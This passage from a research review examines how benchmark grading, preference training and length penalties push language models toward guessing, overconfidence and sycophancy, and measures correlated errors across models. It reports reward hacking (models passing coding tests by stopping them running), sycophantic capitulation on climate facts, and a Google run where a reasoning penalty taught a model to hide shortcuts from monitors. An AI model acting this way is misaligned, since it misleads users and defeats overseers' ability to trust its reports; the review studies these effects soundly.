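Miao and Kearns made a model less calibrated in the first sense by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases, hallucinations fell by half.

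In theoretical work cited in the preprint, Kalavasis and colleagues and Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can avoid hallucinating by saying less, so the practical question is whether training rewards it for saying less when it is unsure.

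### Why a guess never scores less than "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

On average, a guess never scores less than abstaining, and it scores more if it has any chance of being right. When a question has a right answer and a limited number of plausible candidates, at least one candidate must have some chance of being right. The best strategy is therefore never to abstain, however unsure the model is. Subtracting points for wrong answers could make abstaining score better when the model is unsure.

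Even a tiny gain from each guess can improve a model's accuracy ranking. On 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. It will still rank above a model that abstains every time and so gets none right and none wrong.

Even with web search, guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful. The same grading gives no points for clarifying questions, so it also favours models that fill in missing details themselves, as they did in Laban and colleagues' split conversations.

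### Ten benchmarks

To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests) that appeared on four influential leaderboards in 2025. Two of the leaderboards combine existing tests: the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a widely used evaluation project, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models until updates stopped that year. Each of the other two ranks models on a single benchmark.

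| Benchmark | Task | Grading | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | HELM and Open LLM |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice | HELM and Open LLM |
| IFEval | Following detailed writing instructions | Whether the text obeys them | HELM and Open LLM |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the correct answer | HELM |
| WildBench | Real user requests | A model's rating from 1 to 10 | HELM |
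| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | Open LLM |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the correct answer | Open LLM |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | Open LLM |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Whether the repair passes tests | Its own |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with the correct answer | Its own |

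Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". WildBench is the exception, but even there a guess may score higher. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Some of these tests use another model as the grader, which can mark a long wrong answer as correct and so further reward bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about grading from a largely overlapping list of tests.

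Kalai and colleagues chose the ten tests for their influence, so the tests are not a random sample. HELM's safety leaderboard, for example, includes a test of social bias in which the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error for each model, although its main measure is accuracy. The survey shows that the scores that received the most attention in 2025 favoured guessing, but it does not show that every developer ignored other scores.

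### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

In a September 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compared o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, both among OpenAI's smaller models. For the *Nature* version, they ran a similar comparison themselves.

| | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (2025 post) | 22 | 26 | 52 |
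| o4-mini (2025 post) | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini (*Nature*) | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini (*Nature*) | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |

o4-mini had the higher accuracy in both comparisons, even though about three-quarters of its answers were wrong. In the 2025 figures, the newer model was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

The *Nature* version also tests both models with an instruction in the question to make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first comparison only because it abstained. Its extra correct guesses imply that it would have been right on only about one in ten of the questions it had declined, so most of its abstentions avoided a wrong answer.

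The comparison shows that ranking models by accuracy can put the less reliable one first. It does not show that scoring caused o4-mini's errors, because the two models differ in many ways besides how often they guess.

A second experiment in the *Nature* version tests an attempted fix. Models from four companies answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its own two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows results with and without this check. The figures for wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

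| | Correct, % | Wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but every model also lost some right ones. A developer who judged the change by accuracy alone would reject it. This result is stronger evidence than the comparison of two OpenAI models, because it compares each model with itself and holds for models from four companies.

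The first figures in each row also differ between families. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. The models ran at their default settings, so this was not a controlled comparison. But the companies faced the same leaderboards and their models still differed this much, which suggests that scoring is only one influence on how often a model guesses.

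### Whether developers train for these scores

The proof about guessing concerns how answers are scored, not how models behave, so it matters for users only if training pushes models towards whatever earns points. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that scores are "effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data and algorithms, but they cite no evidence for this. Georgia Tech also states in an article about the research that developers adjust models based on their results on standard benchmarks, but the university employs Vempala and so is not an independent source.

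The public evidence of how companies use benchmarks during development is mostly indirect. Google has published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on the same tests. Companies evidently want their models to score well, so they probably consider the scores when choosing between two versions of a model, but the published results don't show whether they do.

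Reiter (2025), in *do llms cheat on benchmarks*, describes ways models get high scores without becoming more useful. Some were trained on data that included the test answers. He also cites work by Baker and colleagues in which models exploited the scoring of coding tests, passing them by preventing them from running. Test answers can end up in training data by accident, so these examples don't show that companies aim for leaderboard positions.

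Post-training can teach a model to guess more directly than leaderboards do. If the program that checks answers during this training awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the proof applies to the training itself, and the model will learn to guess even if nobody looks at a leaderboard.

Other evidence suggests that developers do not pursue accuracy above all else. OpenAI released a newer small model that abstained far more than o4-mini and scored slightly lower. The *Nature* version also mentions that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. OpenAI's 2025 post, which is more cautious than some summaries of it, states that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations but that accuracy rankings motivate developers to build models that guess.

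*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tried to separate two possible causes of fabricated citations, a lack of knowledge and a learned habit of guessing. Naboulsi fixed the predictions in advance, then put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to downloadable models at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some obscure ones, and some none. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

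Asking for sources widened the difference between post-trained and base models, raising fabrication by 41.5 points more in post-trained models, or 47.8 points more in the original, smaller set of models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

That pattern fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where inventing a source was most tempting, and it did not. Another, simpler explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, so they may supply citations because the user asked for them, whether or not they know any. A base model may have fabricated fewer because it often failed to give a proper answer. Naboulsi concludes that reward may be the cause, but that proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward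 during training.

### Objections to the argument

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that scoring cannot be the root cause. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. They think a transformer must continue any text it receives, has no internal state that separates knowledge from ignorance, and fills gaps in its training data with text that sounds coherent. They regard "I don't know" as just a learned phrase, which a model produces when a question resembles earlier ones that had this reply.

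Part of this agrees with the once-seen-fact bound, which also predicts errors where training data are thin. The disagreement is over whether a model has any usable sign that it doesn't know something, and the evidence is against Ackermann and Emanuilov. Nguyen and colleagues used the models' own scores to separate answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. GPT-5-mini also mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Even if "I don't know" is a learned phrase, a model's use of it can still depend on what the model has learned.

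Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and makes the system abstain if the claim fails. It prevented every false answer in their tests. This is good evidence for outside checks on subjects that a database covers, but many questions have no such database. The result also does not show that changes to training or scoring are useless.

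*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* takes a position between the two, arguing that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucinations and that scoring then makes them more common. This can be reconciled with the view of Kalai and colleagues that hallucination is not inevitable. A model that answers a wide range of questions will make some mistakes because its internal signals are imperfect, but the number isn't fixed. Scoring affects how developers balance answering against abstaining.

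Another objection is that models would learn to exploit any new scoring system. KRWG (2026), a public radio station in New Mexico, summarises a *Science* article in which Hao Peng of the University of Illinois predicts that even models trained to say "I don't know" will game the system to earn rewards. A model that receives too much credit for abstaining could learn to decline questions it can answer. But if a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores 0, a model will score higher on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right than by always abstaining. Such scoring discourages needless abstention, although a model could still learn to write vague answers that a grader accepts.

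The same KRWG column argues that admitting ignorance would be financially devastating, because users would move to a competitor that gives a definite answer, even a wrong one. If so, better benchmarks would not be enough to stop models from guessing. OpenAI did release a model that declined half the questions on SimpleQA, but this seems to be weak evidence against the prediction, because the test's questions are unusually hard and few users will have noticed how often the model abstained on them. A chatbot that often declined everyday questions would be a better test of what customers will accept.

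## How post-training rewards quick, clear and agreeable answers

During post-training, raters compare pairs of answers. If they dislike "I don't know" and favour answers that sound sure or agree with them, the model learns to write confident or agreeable answers even when those answers are wrong. Developers can also reward a model for reasoning briefly, which saves money.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

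The reward model gives each answer a score, r. When a rater compares two answers, A and B, the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between their scores into a probability:

P(the rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

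The formula used to train the reward model includes which answer raters chose, but not why they chose it. If raters pick some answers because they are correct and others because they sound confident, the reward model learns to reward both qualities. Tone probably has the most influence on questions whose answers raters can't check.

If raters pick the more assured of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices will score that answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

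When developers train the assistant on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

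If the starting model uses the assured version half the time, training raises that to 88% with β at 0.1 and to 98% with β at 0.05. A model that used the assured version as often as raters chose it would do so only 55% of the time.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same formula to adjust the assistant's own probabilities until they fit the raters' choices. The assistant can therefore also learn a preference for confident-sounding answers through DPO.

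This amplification follows from the mathematics, although real training only approximates the ideal result. It takes experiments to determine whether raters have such a preference and whether reward models learn it.

### Whether raters and reward models favour assurance

Human raters tend to score confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are correct, according to work by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026). Steyvers and colleagues also found that readers trusted answers less when the wording expressed doubt, but those readers were judging whether an answer was right rather than which of two they preferred.

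*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024), the best-known early evidence on reward models, found that they tended to favour answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Most commercial reward models are private, so applying the result to current assistants is an inference.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* deliberately built the bias into a reward. Part of the reward depends on how many of eleven listed words and phrases, including "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt", an answer contains. An answer with three of them earns 3/11, or 0.27, whether it is right or wrong, and this part of the reward is capped at 0.5. The researchers added it to a larger reward for agreeing with the user. This design can test how a biased reward affects a model, but not whether companies' rewards have the same bias.

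### Confidence before and after preference training

OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it. Post-training changed many things about GPT-4 at once, so the comparison doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the decline.

The damage to calibration may also have been easy to undo. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated only until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. The models had therefore kept much of their information about which answers were doubtful.

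Moon's own experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. The developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 have published copies of their models from several stages of post-training. Moon used 500 multiple-choice questions to compare copies saved after the models were trained to imitate example answers with copies saved after preference training. Overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 10.1).

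The comparison uses real training recipes, and only one stage separates the two measurements. But the models have just 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the recipes overlap: OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly all of theirs, and the preference data for all four come from effectively two sources. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a preference for assured answers from a second effect, which would make a model overconfident even if raters cared only about accuracy.

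### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the model has no way to distinguish them from the rest. Training it to imitate correct answers teaches it to give "yes" a probability of 70%. Training that gives a point for each right answer instead favours always writing "yes", which scores an average of 0.70 points per question, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for writing "yes" 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "yes" towards 100%, although the model has no more information about which answers are right.

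Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same credit, including tokens that only affect style. In its experiments, the probabilities of the sampled tokens rose close to 1 during training, even in answers that stayed wrong.

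This sharpening changes the model's internal signal, whereas a preference for assured wording changes the confidence the model states. The two can occur together. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that a GRPO-trained model's stated confidence was also heavily skewed towards overconfidence.

Sharpening may occur even when there is no right answer. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on different mixes of examples about value questions and measured their confidence from 0 (an even spread over the options) to 1 (certainty). After training by imitation, confidence was nearly 1 when the examples all leaned one way and below 0.25 when they were balanced. On the same balanced examples, one other training path left confidence at about 0.5 and another left it above 0.85. The result also depended on the starting model. OLMo-2-7B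 stayed above 0.92 on a path where the average fell to about 0.5.

### Imitation and reward on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the methods by training three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks, one copy by imitation, one with GRPO and one with DPO. They measured confidence much as Steyvers and colleagues had, by using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options or, for free-text answers, by asking the model whether its answer was correct.

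| Further training | Correct, % | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Imitation | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reward training makes confidence less reliable, but the table supports this only in part. Calibration error fell slightly under both GRPO and DPO, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The starting model had already gone through GRPO, so the experiment can't show how well calibrated it was before that. It does show that imitation corrected most of the miscalibration, though the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because the training examples covered the same tasks as the test and included the question about whether an answer was correct.

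The same paper also shows that sharpened confidence makes it harder for an operator to make a model more cautious. Xie and colleagues had each model look up a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence values lay between the two. With the imitation-trained model, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%.

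*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with GRPO were 3% more accurate on average than those trained by imitation, but most of their confidence values stayed near 1, as in the model before training. Training by imitation lowered confidence and brought it closer to accuracy. Only the GRPO models could reason before deciding, so the two groups differed in more than their training objective.

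A third comparison suggests that reward training does not simply ruin confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of maths problems in three ways. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, another was rewarded for right final answers, and a third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

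The researchers measured how concentrated each model's probabilities were before it began to reason, and checked whether this predicted which problems it would solve. They also had each model attempt every problem many times, and compared a vote among all the solutions with a vote among the 10% in which the model was most confident.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions, % correct | Vote among most confident 10%, % correct |
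|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reward for right answers | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Before reasoning, the reward-trained model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. After reasoning, its confidence was more useful than any other model's, while selecting by confidence made the other two trained models perform worse. The score before reasoning measures only how sure a model is of the first token of its reply, so it may reflect a habitual opening more than the problem itself. Even so, software that used this score to decide how much reasoning a question needs would often get the decision backwards.

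Model families differ in how overconfident they are after reward training. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and stated an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and stated 88%. Three short texts can't establish how well calibrated a model is in general, but gaps this large in opposite directions suggest that companies' training choices matter.

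### Penalties for long reasoning

A length penalty gives a model a reason to stop early. A simple version is

reward = c − λ × n/1,000,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens the model writes, and λ is the price of a thousand tokens. If λ is 0.04, going from 500 tokens to 4,000 costs 0.14. Training will then favour the longer reasoning only where it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 14 percentage points.

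The table applies this to three invented questions.

| Question | Right after 500 tokens, % | Right after 4,000 tokens, % | Average reward, short | Average reward, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 97 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Middling | 70 | 80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Hard | 30 | 60 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

On the easy question, the length penalty saves 3,500 tokens with little loss of accuracy, and on the hard one the model still learns to reason at length. The penalty does harm on the middling question, where the model learns to give ten more wrong answers in every hundred. On a question that no amount of reasoning would solve, the formula favours the shortest wrong answer. A developer can avoid rewarding quick failure by applying the penalty only to right answers, but the short version still scores higher on the middling question, by 0.686 to 0.672.

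Such a penalty saves time and money. A model writes its tokens one after another, so at 100 tokens a second the short version takes 5 seconds and the long one 40. At $10 per million tokens, a service answering 100 million questions a day would spend $500,000 a day on short reasoning or $4 million on long. Short answers also make training cheaper, because GRPO samples several for each question. Some of the omitted reasoning would have been useless or harmful anyway, since models can overthink. After training, effort settings let customers choose between longer reasoning and faster, cheaper answers.

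Shorter reasoning can raise or lower accuracy, depending on what it leaves out. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, software abandoned a solution as soon as the model's confidence dropped below a threshold. With 30% of the original tokens, an imitation-trained model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. A reward-trained model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.1% with half the tokens, but was 22.9% with 30%. These gains came from discarding unpromising attempts, so they don't show that penalizing length improves a single attempt. Giskard tested something closer to that by instructing models to be concise, and most became less reliable.

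The effect on calibration is also mixed. The reward-trained model's confidence became informative only after it had settled on an approach, so cutting its reasoning short could remove the most useful confidence estimates. With on-policy distillation, confidence was useful early, but later it could be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. In the study of value questions, models that reasoned first were highly confident whatever the mixture of examples, so more reasoning can also make a model more confident without making it better informed.

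There is little evidence that commercial pressure causes premature answers. Prices and waiting times give companies an obvious motive to penalize length, and the arithmetic shows what such a penalty would do. But companies rarely publish their full reward formulas, and none of these experiments varies a length penalty and measures how often an assistant answers too soon. The models Laban and colleagues tested answered early when facts arrived over several messages, but a habit of answering immediately would explain that without a length penalty.

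Training may push the reasoning and the explanation in a reply toward different lengths. Shorter reasoning costs less to run, but readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more. If raters have a similar preference, training could produce a short calculation followed by a long, polished explanation of its result. This is a guess, but it would fit the long answers to questions about public services.

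### Agreement with the user

A model can earn reward by agreeing with a rater, just as it can by sounding confident. A rater who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that confirms it, and the reward model learns only from the choice. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy.

Good experimental evidence shows that models agree too readily and that people like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with an agreeable model made participants less willing to take responsibility. Fortune (2026) reports that people also trusted and preferred the AI more when it justified their convictions, which gives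 companies little incentive to remove the behavior. The experiments show this preference and its effects, but its presence in companies' training data is inferred.

The broadest recent test concerns facts rather than personal conduct. University College London ran it for UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and presented it at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. The researchers asked 15 models about established climate science, then repeatedly disputed their correct answers. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, every model eventually agreed with false claims. One was that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

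The models initially answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge. Eight out of ten changes to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

Press accounts disagree about that last figure. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* presents it as the share of all challenges that succeeded, while TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* presents it as the share of systems that changed their responses. If models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen 72 points, from 90% to about 18%. It fell 31 to 35 points, which means they gave up roughly 34% to 39% of their correct answers. IBTimes UK's version therefore fits the other numbers better, and it implies that a first mild objection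 changed a little under a third of the correct answers.

"All 15" therefore means that each model gave way on some facts, though not necessarily on most. The finding still supports the claim that model families fail in the same way, but it does not show that they abandoned the same facts, and models may give way more or less often on other subjects. Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, blames the incentive to agree with users. This is plausible, but the experiment tested finished models without varying how they were trained.

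A test in which the user is always wrong also can't show whether a model weighs objections sensibly. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject valid corrections. *SycEval* (2025), summarised in Iyer's *What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"* (2025), separates giving in to a wrong user from accepting a right correction. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of its cases, but that total includes useful corrections. Simply telling a model that it was wrong most often led it to correct a mistake, while objections with citations most often led it into error. The models are now old, but the result for citations points to a lasting problem, because a user can attach a real-looking reference to a false claim.

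Companies now report their own sycophancy tests, though the results can be hard to compare. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complains that Google's safety report compares the new model with different predecessors depending on the measure, so that the new model always comes out ahead. He names sycophancy as the clearest case.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Rewards can also change what a model discloses about its own work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

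Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

At the start, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts were unmentioned. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, with about 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned. Anyone who judged the training by how often hacking-related words appeared would have seen a large improvement while the behavior became more common.

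Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the written reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the accidental run to stop mentioning it. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty made the shortcuts more common, because they may become more common in any training run that still rewards them. The accidental run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

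The run concerned shortcuts, so applying its result to doubts about facts is an inference. The mechanism would be the same, since a grader can penalise only the text it sees. If graders deduct points for expressed doubt, a model can recover them by leaving the doubt out, without becoming more accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that some reasoning models expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of their final answers, although nobody has shown that such a penalty caused the omission.

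Google says in its report that it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, or using those systems' output as a training signal. Mowshowitz thinks indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor. For example, the same model writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so a habit that training rewards in the answer could spread to the reasoning.

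## Whether different models give the same wrong answers

Rewarding confident and agreeable answers can give competing companies' models the same habits, but two models that both guess won't necessarily guess the same thing. Whether their guesses appear to match depends heavily on how researchers estimate the number of matches expected by chance.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) even if their errors are independent. At 50% accuracy, that minimum is 25%. If agreement rises from one generation of models to the next, the models may just have become more accurate.

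A better measure uses only the questions that both models missed:

agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both models missed

In this invented test, two models answer ten questions with four options each.

| Question | Correct option | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | (varies) | correct | correct |
| 6 | B | B | C |
| 7 | D | A | D |
| 8 | C | B | B |
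| 9 | A | D | D |
| 10 | B | C | A |

The models give the same answer to seven of the ten questions, so their overall agreement is 70%. They both miss questions 8, 9 and 10 and choose the same wrong option on two of them, so their agreement when both are wrong is 67%. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

This measure leaves out how often the models miss the same questions. Each model misses four of the ten questions. If their misses were independent, they would overlap on 1.6 questions on average, but here they overlap on three.

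### Results from two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* applied this measure to published answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard and from HELM, which includes commercial models.

| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, usually 10 | 4 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
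| Agreement if wrong options were picked at random | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of models above that chance level | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs agreed much more often than average. On HELM, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, probably because Meta built one from the other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, matched on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Both models missed about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,000 questions, so coincidence is implausible. They may share an underlying model, or the leaderboard's data may contain a mistake.

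The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other features stay the same.

| Feature of the pair | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no consistent data |
| First model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Second model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 |
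| Extra when both are | +0.023 | +0.026 |

On HELM, agreement between two models is linked far more strongly to their accuracy than to whether they share a company. Predicted agreement is 0.135 higher for two models that are each one standard deviation above average accuracy than for two average ones, while a shared company adds only 0.022. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, high accuracy in both models adds 0.050, slightly less than a shared company or architecture does. A user who switches from one leading model to a competitor's may therefore gain less variety than they would expect from a different brand.

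These estimates are probably less precise than they look. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so one unusual model affects many pairs. The features also explain only 34% of the variation between pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 61% on HELM.

### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel and colleagues developed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses every question but subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

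CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with their accuracies would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. A negative score means that they agree less often than independent models would.

CAPA counts two models as agreeing only when they give the same answer. Error consistency, an older measure with the same form, also counts them as agreeing when both are wrong but their answers differ, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score.

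If every question has k options, the expected agreement is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first part covers matching right answers and the second covers matching wrong ones. Observed agreement is the chance that the models would match if each picked an option according to its own probabilities. If researchers have only the models' final choices, they can treat each choice as having a probability of 1. In the ten-question test, observed agreement is then 0.70, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.413, and CAPA is 0.49.

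The probabilities matter when a model gives two options nearly equal probability. If one model gives A 51% and B 49%, and another gives A 49% and B 51%, they choose opposite answers even though their probabilities are almost identical.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both MMLU-Pro and BBH. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

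The trend matches the regression results, but both studies calculate chance agreement using the weak assumption that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

### Tempting options and wrong answer keys

Most people who don't know that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say it is Sydney. If two strangers both give that wrong answer, it doesn't show that they had the same teacher. Test designers often write wrong options to be tempting, so any two test-takers will pick the same wrong option more often than they would by choosing at random.

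In *DialToM* (2026), a test of predicting how conversations will develop, human participants without special training who chose a wrong option were generally drawn to the same one, as the test's designers had intended. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise attributes many of its models' shared errors to attractive wrong options.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models make independent errors spread evenly over the options. If both models are truly right 60% of the time, they give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. If both are truly right 90% of the time, the figure is 73%, because most of the shared answers that are marked wrong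 are actually right.

Wrong answer keys alone can therefore make accurate models appear to share more errors, the trend both leaderboard studies found. How much of the trend wrong keys explain depends on how many there are.

Wrong answer keys were a minor cause of shared errors in at least one case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates, so there were no answer options to choose from. The errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, 30 estimates from different models contain about as much information as 1.65 independent ones (30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591)). An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. The correlation could still come from the way the questions were written,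 or from similar training text.

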